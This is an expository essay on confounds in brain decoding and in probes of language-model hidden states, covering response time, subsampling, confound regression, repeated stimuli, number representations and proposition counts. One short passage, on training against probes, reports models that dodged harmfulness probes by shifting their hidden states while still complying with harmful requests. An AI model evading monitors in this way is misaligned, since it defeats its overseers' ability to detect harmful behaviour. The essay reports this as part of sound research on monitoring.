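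A region in the posterior medial frontal cortex is usually more active on trials with conflicting information, which also take longer. *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* (2013) compared conflicting and non-conflicting trials with equal response times and found no difference in the region's activity. This could mean that the region never responded to conflict, but the researchers consider the findings consistent with the theory that it monitors conflict, because greater conflict should produce both more activity and slower responses. Sustained attention, arousal or effort would also explain why activity rises with response time. Matching on response time can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict that relationship.

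Even when response time is only a nuisance, subtracting its effect can also remove signal about the rule. Suppose a voxel responds only to the rule, and the participant's response times have a correlation of 0.6 with the rule. A regression on response time will explain 0.6², or 36%, of the voxel's variance, and the correction will remove that share. If the correlation is 1, the correction will remove all of the variance. Therefore, if the rule can still be decoded after a well-made correction, that is good evidence that the decoder uses something besides response time, but a failure to decode it is weaker evidence that the decoder used only response time.

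### Discarding participants to balance a confound

The obvious corrections for a confound can themselves distort decoding accuracy. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested these corrections on a confound with a known, strong effect. They trained decoders to tell whether a person was a man or a woman from structural brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. Men's brains are larger on average, and a researcher interested in local differences would want to exclude overall size. In this sample, brain size correlated with gender at about 0.6. Used alone, it gave prediction scores of 0.78 or 0.81, depending on the tissue measured, where chance was 0.5.

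They first tried subsampling, discarding people until the correlation between brain size and gender was no longer statistically significant. This left 117 people for the grey-matter analysis and 131 for the white-matter one. The decoders then did better in many of the analyses, even though having fewer people and no help from brain size should have made them do worse.

Snoek and colleagues found that subsampling tends to discard the people who are hard to classify. This can happen even though subsampling doesn't use the decoder's predictions. Suppose, for example, that a brain measurement is one unit higher in men than in women of the same brain size, and one unit lower in people with large brains than in people of the same gender with small brains. The decoder's only input is this measurement.

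| | Measurement | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, large brain | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Men, small brain | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Women, large brain | −1 | 20 | 20 |
| Women, small brain | 0 | 80 | 20 |

Before subsampling, 160 of the 200 people have a measurement of 0, half of them men and half women, so the decoder can only guess their sex. It gets 80 of these right and all 40 of the others, for an accuracy of 60%. Balancing brain size removes 60 large-brained men and 60 small-brained women, all of whom have a measurement of 0. The decoder now gets 60 of the remaining 80 people right, or 75%, although the measurement is no more informative about any individual than before.

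In simulations with 200 samples and five features, subsampling kept accuracy at chance when there was almost no true signal. When there was some true signal, accuracy after subsampling matched or exceeded that of the uncorrected decoder, as long as the confounded part of the signal was small. To find out why accuracy could rise after subsampling, Snoek and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets and examined the one with the largest increase, from 0.589 to 0.801. In it, the decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded samples but only 20% of those retained. Because this was the most extreme case, these figures don't indicate a typical bias. However, the retained people were also easier to classify in the real brain scans.

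They call the increase a bias and reject the method. In the invented example, whether it is a bias depends on which population the question is about. The 75% figure would be correct for a population in which brain size and gender were unrelated, because brain size would no longer hide the difference between men and women, but it is wrong for people in general. Either way, a researcher who subsamples can't assume that accuracy will fall if the decoder was relying on the confound.

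### Subtracting the confound before or during testing

The more common correction is confound regression. For each voxel, the researcher fits a linear regression that predicts the signal from the confound, then subtracts the prediction from the signal. This is the subtraction used in a partial correlation, applied only to the brain data. Giving the decoder the confound as an extra input would not solve the problem, because accuracy would go up and the researcher still could not tell which input was responsible.

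Researchers test decoders by cross-validation. They divide the data into subsets called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. Many had run the regression once on the whole data set before dividing it. When Snoek and colleagues did so, the scores fell below chance in all the white-matter analyses and some of the grey-matter ones. A decoder with no information should score at chance on average, so scores reliably below chance suggest that the correction itself introduced a pattern.

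The extreme case, in which the confound and gender are perfectly aliased, shows where the pattern comes from. Take ten men and ten women. Regressing out the confound on all twenty leaves every voxel with an average of exactly 0 in each group. Now leave out one man, whose signal in some voxel is +9. The other nine men must average −1, while the women still average 0. The decoder learns that low signals mean "man" and classifies the left-out man as a woman. If his signal is −9, the other men average +1, so the decoder learns the opposite rule and is wrong again. The same happens with each person in turn, so accuracy is 0%.

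With a weaker correlation, the regression leaves some difference between the averages, but the voxels are still less related to gender than they would be by chance in random data. A relation that appears in the training folds then tends to reverse in the test fold. The bias increases with the number of voxels and with the correlation between the confound and the target.

Snoek and colleagues fix this by running the regression within each fold. They estimate the effect of brain size from the training data alone, then subtract that estimate from both the training and the test data. In the extreme example, the nine remaining men and ten women would then have equal averages, so the decoder would have nothing to learn and would correctly perform at chance. The negative bias disappeared in both the real and the simulated data.

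| Method | Effect on accuracy | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Often too high | Discards people who are hard to classify |
| Regression on the whole data set | Too low, sometimes below chance | Makes relations in the training data reverse in the test data |
| Regression within each fold | No such bias found | Estimates the confound's effect without the test data |

They conclude that only the last method controls for confounds properly. It is the best of the three, but it still removes real signal that correlates with the confound.

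These findings also weaken the original case against rule decoding. Snoek and colleagues list Todd and colleagues among those who ran the regression on the whole data set, which biases accuracy downwards, so the correction may have caused some of the disappearance of rule decoding. The size of the bias would depend on how strongly response time correlated with the rule in each participant, so measuring it would require a new analysis of the data. The argument about the two participants is unaffected, because it concerns what decoding accuracy can detect and does not depend on the correction.

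### Repeated pictures in EEG

Regression doesn't help when the nuisance variable is the identity of the stimulus. Suppose a decoder must tell from brain activity whether a person is looking at a face or a fruit. Each picture belongs to one category, so subtracting everything that depends on the picture also subtracts everything that depends on the category. The researcher can instead change which data the decoder trains on.

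Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, studied this problem in a public data set of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Ten people each saw 72 pictures from six categories, with every picture shown 72 times. Of 19 papers that decoded the categories from these recordings, 18 tested their decoders on new responses to the same pictures used in training. A decoder could therefore label a response correctly by identifying the particular face shown, without having learned anything common to faces.

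To measure the effect, Kilgallen and colleagues trained each decoder once, then tested it on new responses to pictures used in training and on responses to pictures absent from training. For eight decoders from the affected papers, accuracy was 4.46 to 7.94 percentage points higher on familiar pictures. The most affected decoder scored 51.26% on familiar pictures and 43.32% on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give about 17%. Decoders that scored higher on familiar pictures also had their accuracy overestimated more, by about 0.26 points for each additional point.

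Kilgallen and colleagues found that the best decoder from the later papers led the original study's decoder by 11.44 points on familiar pictures and still led by 7.96 on new ones. Much of the advance was therefore real, at least in their reproduction. These results don't fully support their statement that the later papers' improvements over the original study appear to vanish once the confound is removed.

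Kilgallen and colleagues also tested fourteen decoders on twelve arbitrary groups of pictures, each with one picture from every original category, so that nothing distinguished one group from another. On pictures also used in training, the decoders scored between 9.92% and 19.50%, and all but one were significantly above the chance level of about 8.3%. None was significantly above chance on new pictures. The meaningless groups work much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags for words. Kilgallen and colleagues note that someone could use the flawed test, with the same faces in training and testing, to claim that people sense one another's star signs.

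Their solution is to hold out one picture from each category at a time, along with every response to it. This keeps a decoder from benefiting by recognising a picture, but it can still benefit from features that pictures in a category share. If all the fruit in a collection is round and brightly coloured, a decoder that detects colour will do well on new fruit too.

### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, the philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argue that the inference from decoding to representation is itself faulty. They reject as false what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that if information can be decoded from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. They consider decodability a poor guide to the content of neural representations. Snoek and colleagues cite them for the related point that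 researchers often tacitly assume that a decoder uses only information about the variable it predicts.

The argument for the dictum begins with successful decoding, which shows that the activity contains information about the rule. A linear decoder is so simple that another brain area could perform the same calculation, so the information is available to the brain. If it is available, the brain probably uses it, which is a large part of what people mean by representation.

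The first step holds only in a weak sense. Responses to the 72 pictures did contain information about the twelve meaningless groups, because anyone who can identify a picture can look up its group, but no brain area represents those groups. The same applies to the two people with opposite difficulties, whose signals predict the rule through response time.

The second step assumes that the decoder and the brain have access to the same information. An fMRI decoder works on changes in blood oxygen, whereas neurons receive signals from other neurons. The researcher also labels every training trial with the rule that was in force. Even if another brain area could in principle learn the same calculation, the third step, from availability to use, would need separate evidence.

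A defender of the dictum can reply that successful decoding is meant to be strong evidence of representation, not proof. How strong the evidence is depends on how often decoding would succeed without a rule representation. Suppose that decoding succeeds in nine of ten regions that represent the rule and in six of ten that track only response time. Success then multiplies the odds that a region represents the rule by only 1.5. If, after a correction for response time, decoding succeeds in seven of the ten rule regions and one of the ten response-time regions, success multiplies the odds by 7. Ritchie and colleagues are right that accuracy alone is not strong evidence, but decoding can be a reasonable guide when the experiment makes it unlikely to succeed under the main alternative explanations.

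They propose linking decoding to behaviour. If the brain uses the patterns that the decoder separates, trials far from the decoder's boundary should be easy, and people should respond faster on them. Response time then becomes part of the evidence for representation, whereas Todd and colleagues treated it as the confound. Checking each rule separately can reconcile the two uses. In the first invented participant, the signal rises with response time and the boundary is at 9. Under rule B, the trials furthest below the boundary are the fastest, as the proposal predicts. Under rule A, the trials furthest above it are the slowest. A region that responds only to response time therefore passes the test under rule B but fails it under rule A.

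## Value, digit count and rank in number representations

Researchers can choose the numbers in a language model's prompt, but the choice is difficult because a number's value, digit count and rank increase together. For example, 4,200 is larger than 42, has more digits, and comes later when a list is sorted by size. A probe that predicts a number's size from a hidden state may therefore be using its value, its digit count or its rank among nearby numbers.

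Researchers disagree about how language models' hidden states encode numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they place numbers on a compressed line, where the gaps between numbers shrink as the numbers grow, much like the logarithmic number line that psychologists attribute to people. Other researchers have found a linear encoding, or a separate circular code for each digit. Of these patterns, digit count most closely matches the logarithmic line, because a number's digit count and its base-10 logarithm both increase by one when the number is multiplied by ten.

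### How far digit count goes

Suppose a researcher picks numbers spread evenly in logarithm over K powers of ten. With K = 4, the numbers run from 1 to just under 10,000, and as many lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. The base-10 logarithm is then uniform between 0 and K, so its variance is K²/12. Numbers with the same digit count fill an interval of width 1, within which the variance is 1/12. A probe that knows only the digit count can predict the middle of the interval, which leaves that 1/12 unexplained. The share of the variance it explains, known as R², is

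1 − (1/12)/(K²/12) = 1 − 1/K².

For K = 4 this is 94%. A probe could reach that score without distinguishing 1,000 from 9,999.

Sampling the raw values evenly gives a very different result. Four-digit numbers make up 9,000 of the integers from 1 to 9,999. The variance of all the values is about 8.33 million, and the average variance among numbers with the same digit count is about 6.08 million, so digit count explains about 27% of the variance.

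| Numbers sampled | Quantity predicted | R² from digit count alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly in logarithm, 2 powers of ten | Log value | 75% |
| Evenly in logarithm, 4 powers of ten | Log value | 94% |
| Evenly in logarithm, 8 powers of ten | Log value | 98% |
| Evenly in value, 1 to 9,999 | Value | 27% |
| Evenly in value, 1,000 to 9,999 | Value | 0% |

The last row does not fully solve the problem, because it makes the first digit a more useful cue. The first digit divides the four-digit numbers into nine equal intervals, so by the same reasoning it explains 1 − 1/81, or about 99%, of the variance in value, and a probe that reads only that digit would look almost perfect.

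### Value and rank in a list

Now suppose the numbers come in lists, and a researcher wants to know whether a network encodes each number's rank. Draw n numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and pick one of them at random. Call its value V and its rank R, with 1 for the smallest. A number of rank R has an average value of R/(n + 1), so the covariance of V and R is the variance of R divided by n + 1. The variance of R is (n² − 1)/12, which makes the covariance (n − 1)/12. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(1/12) and √((n² − 1)/12), gives

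correlation = √((n − 1)/(n + 1)).

For lists of ten, the correlation between value and rank is 0.90. A probe that reads only value will therefore look like a good probe for rank, and the problem gets worse as lists get longer. Rank is correlated here with the content of the items, whereas in the monkeys' action sequences it was correlated with time.

In a pair, the correlation between a number's value and its rank is only 0.58, but a probe given just the first number is still right 75% of the time if it labels that number the larger whenever it is above the median of the range. The baseline for a probe that compares two such numbers is therefore 75%, not 50%.

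### Stimuli that separate the three

A number's value determines its digit count, so no set of ordinary numerals can pair every value with every digit count. But the numbers 120, 980, 1,020 and 8,300 are enough to tell the two apart. Each number goes in the middle of a list of three, once between 40 and 60 and once between 20,000 and 30,000. These eight lists allow three useful comparisons.

| Comparison | Value | Digit count | Rank |
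|---|---|---|---|
| 980 and 1,020, same companions | 4% higher | 3 to 4 | Same |
| 120 and 980, same companions | 8 times higher | Same | Same |
| 980 with large and with small companions | Same | Same | Smallest to largest |

A score based on log value should change about fifty times as much in the second comparison as in the first. A score based on digit count changes only in the first, and a score based on rank changes only in the third.

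But in these lists, small companions always occur with a high rank, so a probe could be detecting the size of the companions instead. Adding lists with 400 and 600 as companions helps, because 120 is then the smallest in its list and each of the other three numbers is the largest in its list. Within those added lists, though, rank again increases with value. Rank is a relation between a number and its companions, so if either stays fixed, rank depends only on the other.

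Nuisance edits can also separate value from digit count. Writing 980 as "0980" adds a digit without changing the value, and writing it in words removes the digits. Leading zeros are rare in ordinary text, though, so a change in the probe's score might only reflect the unusual input.

### Distances across a digit boundary

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) made the first of these comparisons at 10 and at 100, using six models of up to about 9 billion parameters. For each pair of numbers between 4 and 20, Cacioli measured the distance between their hidden states and predicted it from the difference in log value. Adding a predictor for whether the pair straddled 10 explained a further 5–27% of the variance across the models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere, while around 15, where no digit is added,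 the ratio stayed close to 1.

Digit count, or something that changes with it, therefore affects the hidden states beyond what log value predicts. The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 showed the effect even though its tokenizer encodes both "9" and "10" as single tokens.

A companion preprint, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), estimates how much log value and digit count each contribute to the distances between hidden states. It uses 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, chosen so that digit count alone explains about 86% of the variance in their logarithms. Cacioli used both properties to predict the distances and calculated a partial R² for each, the share of the remaining variance it explains once the other is accounted for. This was 55–63% for log value and 8–15% for digit count. Digit count alone therefore doesn't account for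 compression that looks logarithmic, at least in these models.

In the same preprint, a linear probe for log value has an R² of exactly 1 at every layer. The hidden states have 4,096 entries and there are only 26 numbers, so the probe could fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Cacioli recognises that this fit is useless for choosing a layer.

To study order without digits, Cacioli replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt gave no information about the words' order, the hidden states showed no order. When a preamble gave the order, the distances between hidden states followed rank closely, and the boundary effect was about 2 to 16 times smaller than with real numbers. A network can therefore represent order among items that have neither digits nor values. But if the preamble lists the words in order, their rank is confounded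 with their position in the prompt.

### Similar as strings or as numbers

Two numbers can also resemble each other in spelling. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. The string distance (Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one numeral into the other. The numeric distance is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, with a tiny constant to handle zero. For example, 685 is one edit from 785 and 791 is two, but their numeric distances from 785 are 0.13 and 0.008.

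The sampling controls for tokenisation, because each of these integers is one token in these models. It also limits the effect of digit count, since 90% of the integers have three digits. On average, numeric distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, string distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. String distance therefore explains about 12 percentage points that numeric distance does not, and about 9 points are shared between them.

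The balance between numeric and string distance depends on the prompt. When the researchers wrote the numbers as int(785), which in programming marks an integer, numeric distance explained 65% and string distance 16%. With str(785), which marks a string, the figures were 41% and 31%.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Marjieh and colleagues also trained two linear probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. One probe predicted the numeric distance between the two integers, and the other predicted their string distance. The reported correlations are enough to calculate partial correlations that control for each distance in turn.

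| Probe | Correlation with numeric distance | Correlation with string distance | Numeric, string removed | String, numeric removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| String | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The two distances have a correlation of only 0.27, so controlling for one changes little. The numeric probe mostly measures numeric distance. String distance explains about 15% of the variance that numeric distance leaves unexplained, but this is only 2% of the total. The string probe measures a mixture of the two, and nearly half the strength of its correlation comes from numeric distance even after the correction.

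Marjieh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model's representations of numbers and strings are entangled. That is plausible, but the probes read the hidden state just before the model gives its similarity rating. That state presumably contains the upcoming rating, which mixes the two distances. A probe that relied partly on the rating would reflect both distances even if the model represented value and spelling separately at earlier tokens.

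A behavioural test doesn't have this problem. The researchers said they needed a test tube with a concentration of, for example, 785 parts per million, and offered the models 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the option closer in spelling 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Spelling can therefore affect a model's decisions about quantity, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

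### Recovering the exact integer

Digit count can explain a high R² but isn't enough to identify an integer. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) scored the probes in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* by exact matches on the integers from 0 to 999. A probe that used only digit count could predict one integer of each length correctly, for an accuracy of 3 in 1,000.

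They worked with embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before a model's first layer. Each integer has only one embedding, so they tested the probes on integers left out of training, in 20 rounds. Their most successful probe assumes that the embeddings encode numbers with waves of different frequencies. It calculates a pattern of sine and cosine values for each integer from 0 to 999, reduces the embedding to 100 dimensions, and picks the integer whose pattern fits best. This works for unseen integers because the waves have a value at every integer.

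The probe was nearly perfect on most models and clearly better than the linear and logarithmic probes. Its accuracy on shuffled embeddings was zero, so it wasn't memorising. The shuffling test serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random tags, and is harder to pass because the probe has never seen the test items.

Perfect recovery of the integers from 0 to 999 is good evidence against digit count or approximate size as the whole explanation. It doesn't separate value from spelling, because each of these integers has exactly one ordinary spelling in digits. A network that stored the hundreds, tens and units digits separately, without representing quantity, would also allow perfect recovery, even for unseen integers. Separating value from spelling would require a second notation, such as number words.

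A poor score on this probe is not evidence of poor arithmetic either. The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B mostly lack the wave pattern and the probe does badly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to hidden states in later layers and to numbers in ordinary sentences about times, medicine and cooking as well as arithmetic. They again tested on numbers absent from training, and accuracy was above 90% in most cases. Probes trained on artificial maths prompts worked on other maths prompts but generalised poorly to natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both. A probe that recovers numbers from a single kind of prompt may therefore depend on features of that prompt.

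### Probes that outperform the model's answers

Many language models have trouble comparing numbers written in different notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) put such questions to seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered correctly 50–70% of the time, but had no trouble when both numbers were in the same notation. Linear probes on the models' hidden states identified the larger number with 93.5–98.9% accuracy.

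Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to predict the log value of a single number, which reached an R² above 0.998 for Mistral 7B. Their data had equal numbers of pairs for each length from two to nine digits, so K = 8 and digit count alone would explain about 98% of the variance. Digit count is especially easy to read in scientific notation, because the probe takes the hidden state at the numeral's last token, which is normally part of the exponent.

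The remaining 2% or less is still informative, because a probe that used only digit count would leave at least six times as much variance unexplained as this one did. But a probe that also used the first digit could reach an R² above 99.9%, so R² can't show whether this probe uses anything further. The median relative error shows that it does. This probe's was 2.3%, while a probe that used only digit count and the first digit would have a median error of roughly 5–7%, depending on how the numbers were drawn.

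The probe also decodes something closer to notation than to abstract value. When trained on one notation and tested on the other, it reached an R² of only 0.56 or 0.34, depending on the direction. A probe trained and tested on numbers in real scientific papers reached an R² of 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the 2.3% error to overfitting to a very specific prompt format.

The comparison probes have a better design, since both numbers in a pair appear to have the same number of digits. Digit count then can't reveal which is larger, and the probes score well above the 75% available from one number alone. However, whole numbers of equal length have the same numerical and alphabetical order, as with 57 and 58, so a probe could succeed by comparing leading digits without using magnitude. Pairs such as 9.1 × 10² and 1,200 would distinguish the two orders, because alphabetical order gives the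 wrong answer, but digit count would reveal which number is larger. A good test set would therefore need both kinds of pair.

The probes' success also does not prove that the model has compared the numbers. If the final hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers along two directions, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and read the sign. For four of the seven models, the comparison probe did much better than comparing the two values predicted by separate probes. This suggests that the final state contains more information than those noisy estimates, but not that the model itself has ranked the numbers.

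The gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' is also partly due to unequal training. The probes learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, whereas the models saw one worked example. Llama 2 and Mistral mostly chose the second number regardless of the values, and with the example reversed, Llama 2 always chose the first. After ordinary finetuning on the same pairs, the models' answers were 91.6% accurate on average, compared with 96.4% for the original probes. The information was available, as the title claims, but most of the apparent gap closes once the models are also trained on the task.

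### Training on the probe's loss

Yuchi and colleagues then used the probe to train the model. Finetuning normally adjusts a model to reduce its language-modelling loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct text. They added the comparison probe's loss, which is high when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct order:

total loss = language-modelling loss + 0.02 × probe loss.

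The probe was nine tenths of the way through the network, and training adjusted the probe and the model together. To reduce the second term, the model had to make the order of the two numbers easier to read from its hidden states at that depth.

The models' answers were 57.3% accurate on average before finetuning, 91.6% after ordinary finetuning and 94.8% with the probe loss. The gain of 3.22 points is over ordinary finetuning, not over the base models as the paper's abstract states. A DeepSeek distillation of Qwen improved by 11.1 points, while the other six models gained an average of 1.9 and one of them, Llama 3.1, got slightly worse. The researchers chose the loss weight of 0.02 and the probe's position by trying many settings on validation data, which gave this method more chances to do well than ordinary finetuning had. A modest benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

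Before the training, the probe's high accuracy was a finding about a network that had developed without the probe, but afterwards it mainly shows that the training worked. It can't be used as evidence that the model would have represented order this way by itself. Yuchi and colleagues avoid this mistake by judging the result from the model's answers. But their test pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs, so a model that had learned to compare digits alphabetically would also pass.

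Kadlčík and colleagues did something similar on a very small scale. Their probe misread the embeddings of four numbers in Llama 3 1B: 0, 4, 977 and 999. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted these embeddings to reduce its loss. The error rate then fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving the four numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. The probe's correct readings of the new embeddings are no longer informative, because the researchers optimised for them, but the arithmetic is an independent check.

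Such checks matter because a model may learn to evade the probe, in keeping with Goodhart's law. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained against fixed probes for harmfulness. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests because their hidden states had only moved across the probe's boundary. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* cites earlier work in which training with lie detectors led models either to be honest or to evade detection, depending on the set-up.

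The labels in the number experiments make evasion less of a danger. The loss rewards the correct order for each pair, so a model can't reduce the loss by pushing every hidden state to the same side of the boundary. It can still reduce the loss by using any confound that gives the correct label.

### Several numbers attached to one entity

In the examples so far, the number was written in the prompt. A language model may also have memorised several numbers about a city or a person, and these are often correlated. Cities that cover more area tend to have more inhabitants, so a probe trained to predict population might be detecting area instead.

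Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, studied how language models represent correlated numerical attributes, using Wikidata data on places and people. In large samples, the rank correlation was 0.57 between area and population, 0.96 between birth and death year, and 0.98 between birth year and the year a person started working. They asked four language models questions such as "What is the area of Texas?" and trained probes for each attribute on the hidden states using partial least squares. This method first reduces the hidden states to a few directions that vary most with the target.

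Each pair of attributes has two partial correlations, fidelity and contamination. Fidelity is the correlation between a probe's predictions and its own attribute, controlling for the other attribute. Contamination is measured by applying the same probe to questions about the other attribute. It is the correlation between the probe's predictions and that other attribute, controlling for the probe's own. Approximate values for Llama 3.1 8B follow.

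| Probe trained on | Other attribute | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |
| Birth year | Start of work | Above 0.3 | Below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |

Takagi and colleagues conclude that population dominates area and birth year dominates the start of work, perhaps because the training text mentions the dominant attributes more often. They also find that the start-of-work probe predicts birth year better than the birth-year probe does.

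The low fidelity for years isn't strong evidence of confounding. If a pure probe for birth year predicts birth year plus random noise, its predictions might have a correlation of 0.9 with birth year. If the start of work correlates with birth year at 0.98, the probe's partial correlation is only 0.38. If the two attributes had a correlation of 0.57, as area and population do, the same probe's partial correlation would be 0.86. Fidelities for the two kinds of pair therefore can't be compared directly, and a fidelity below 0.2 could come from a pure but less accurate probe.

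High contamination has another possible explanation. The probe for the year someone started work is applied to hidden states from a question about birth, where the model is presumably about to output a birth year. If the network uses one direction for "the year in the coming answer", the probe will read birth years there and starting years when the question is about work. It would then be contaminated by this definition but accurate on the questions it was trained on. A more direct test would use only questions about work and check whether the probe's predictions vary with birth year among people who started work in the same year. Few people would be available for that comparison, because birth year and starting year have a correlation of 0.98.

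Takagi and colleagues note that their method handles only one confounding attribute at a time. A city's area and population may both correlate with its fame or its country's wealth, and removing one of these attributes leaves the others in place.

Their last experiment changed the nuisance directly. Before asking for a city's area, they gave the models up to eight examples of other cities with their areas. These examples are irrelevant to the question, but the models' answers shifted towards the average of the example areas, even after the researchers removed the effect of the true area. The shift was larger with more examples and in smaller models. The probes' readings of the hidden states moved in the same direction. A probe for a city's area can therefore respond to unrelated numbers in the prompt.

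## Length, word meaning and probability in probes of text

Sentences have even more properties that vary together than numbers do. Longer sentences usually say more. Grammatically linked words are usually related in meaning, like "drink" and "coffee". Language models tend to give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. A probe for how much a sentence says, how its words connect or whether it is grammatical may therefore be detecting length, word meaning or probability instead.

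### Counting propositions

A proposition here is a minimal unit of meaning. "The old bridge, built in 1890, collapsed" contains about three: the bridge was old, it dated from 1890, and it collapsed. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) trained probes to predict how many propositions people would find in a sentence. The probes were linear regressions on sentence embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole sentence. The data were 6,093 Wikipedia sentences that three people had each divided into propositions, with 539 held out for testing.

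Psychologists have counted propositions by rule since the 1970s, and a program called CPIDR automates the count using parts of speech. Li and colleagues compared the probes with CPIDR, a count of verbs and event nouns such as "collapse", and the number of tokens. The last column below covers 2,341 pairs of sentences with equal token counts but different numbers of propositions, where guessing would get 50%.

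| Predictor | Rank correlation with human count | Same, with token count removed | Equal-length pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, MiniLM (2021) | 0.83 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Probe, Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 0.77 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Probe, Qwen3 4B (2025) | 0.79 | 0.46 | 71% |
| Token count | 0.81 | About 0 | Undefined |
| CPIDR | 0.66 | −0.18 | 42% |
| Verbs and event nouns | 0.57 | −0.06 | 48% |

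Counting tokens predicts the answer better than two of the three probes do. CPIDR's correlation of 0.66 comes entirely from length, and on pairs of equal length CPIDR is wrong more often than right. It fails as a measure of how many propositions these annotators would find. Its average error was 6.2 propositions, when the average sentence had only 4.2, presumably because it counts much smaller units than the annotators did. This doesn't undermine the best-known use of such counts, which linked sparse writing in nuns' early autobiographies to Alzheimer's disease decades later, because that research used idea density, the number of propositions per word, to predict a different outcome.

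Accounting for length weakens the claim for the probes but doesn't refute it. Token count leaves about 34% of the variance in the human counts unexplained, and the best probe explains about 24% of this remainder, or 8% of the total. Something other than length must account for that 8%, but it need not be the number of propositions. Two sentences of 20 tokens can also differ in their commas, conjunctions and subject matter. The probes probably don't just count verbs and event nouns, since the result for those was at chance level, but nobody tested the other possibilities.

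Li and colleagues also report that the probes match the agreement between human annotators, which they treat as a ceiling. Two annotators' counts had a correlation of 0.735. Token count has a higher correlation than that with the reference annotation used in the test, because the reference was vetted and is less noisy than a typical annotator's counts. Matching human agreement is therefore not evidence that the probes detect anything beyond length. A better comparison would be how often two annotators agree on which of two equally long sentences contains more propositions.

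The probes are most useful for long sentences. Among sentences with at least 36 tokens, the MiniLM probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the human count of propositions, compared with 0.46 for token count. But the probes underestimated the count for the longest tenth of sentences by 1.5 to 2.3 propositions on average.

An earlier pilot study had given quite different results. It used only 48 sentences and rescaled the embeddings using the same sentences on which it tested the probes. The 2021 model appeared far worse than a modern one, with partial correlations of 0.14 and 0.58 respectively. Li and colleagues retracted these figures after finding that the procedure could nearly reproduce the held-out answers because there were so many more dimensions than sentences. The mistake was similar to one Snoek and colleagues had found in brain decoding, where correcting the data before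 dividing it made decoders look worse than they were, but here it inflated a probe's performance.

### The difficulty of maths problems

Length is a much weaker confound for some other properties. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state of a maths problem's last token to predict how difficult people had rated the problem. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.87. When the researchers controlled for prompt length, topic and first-token entropy (the model's uncertainty about how to begin its answer), the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for Qwen, from 0.87 to 0.43 for a DeepSeek distillation of Qwen, and from 0.82 to 0.29 for Llama.

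They controlled for all three nuisances at once, but a simple bound helps to separate them. Suppose the probe alone explains a share p² of the variance in difficulty, and a nuisance alone explains a share r². The two together explain at least p², so the probe must explain at least

(p² − r²) / (1 − r²)

of what the nuisance leaves. For Llama, p is 0.82 and entropy has a correlation of only 0.175 with difficulty, so controlling for entropy alone could not have brought the probe's correlation below 0.81. To bring it down to 0.29, the three nuisances together must explain at least 64% of the variance in difficulty. The paper also gives a correlation of 0.10 between difficulty and a number of tokens. If this refers to the prompt, topic must be responsible for most of the drop.

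A probe could use topic to predict difficulty, for example by recognising a topology problem and predicting the average difficulty of topology problems. A second test suggests that the probes use more than topic. Lee and colleagues applied them without retraining to 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty. The correlations with difficulty were 0.25 to 0.47 overall and 0.22 to 0.49 on average within a single subject, so differences between subjects explain little of the result.

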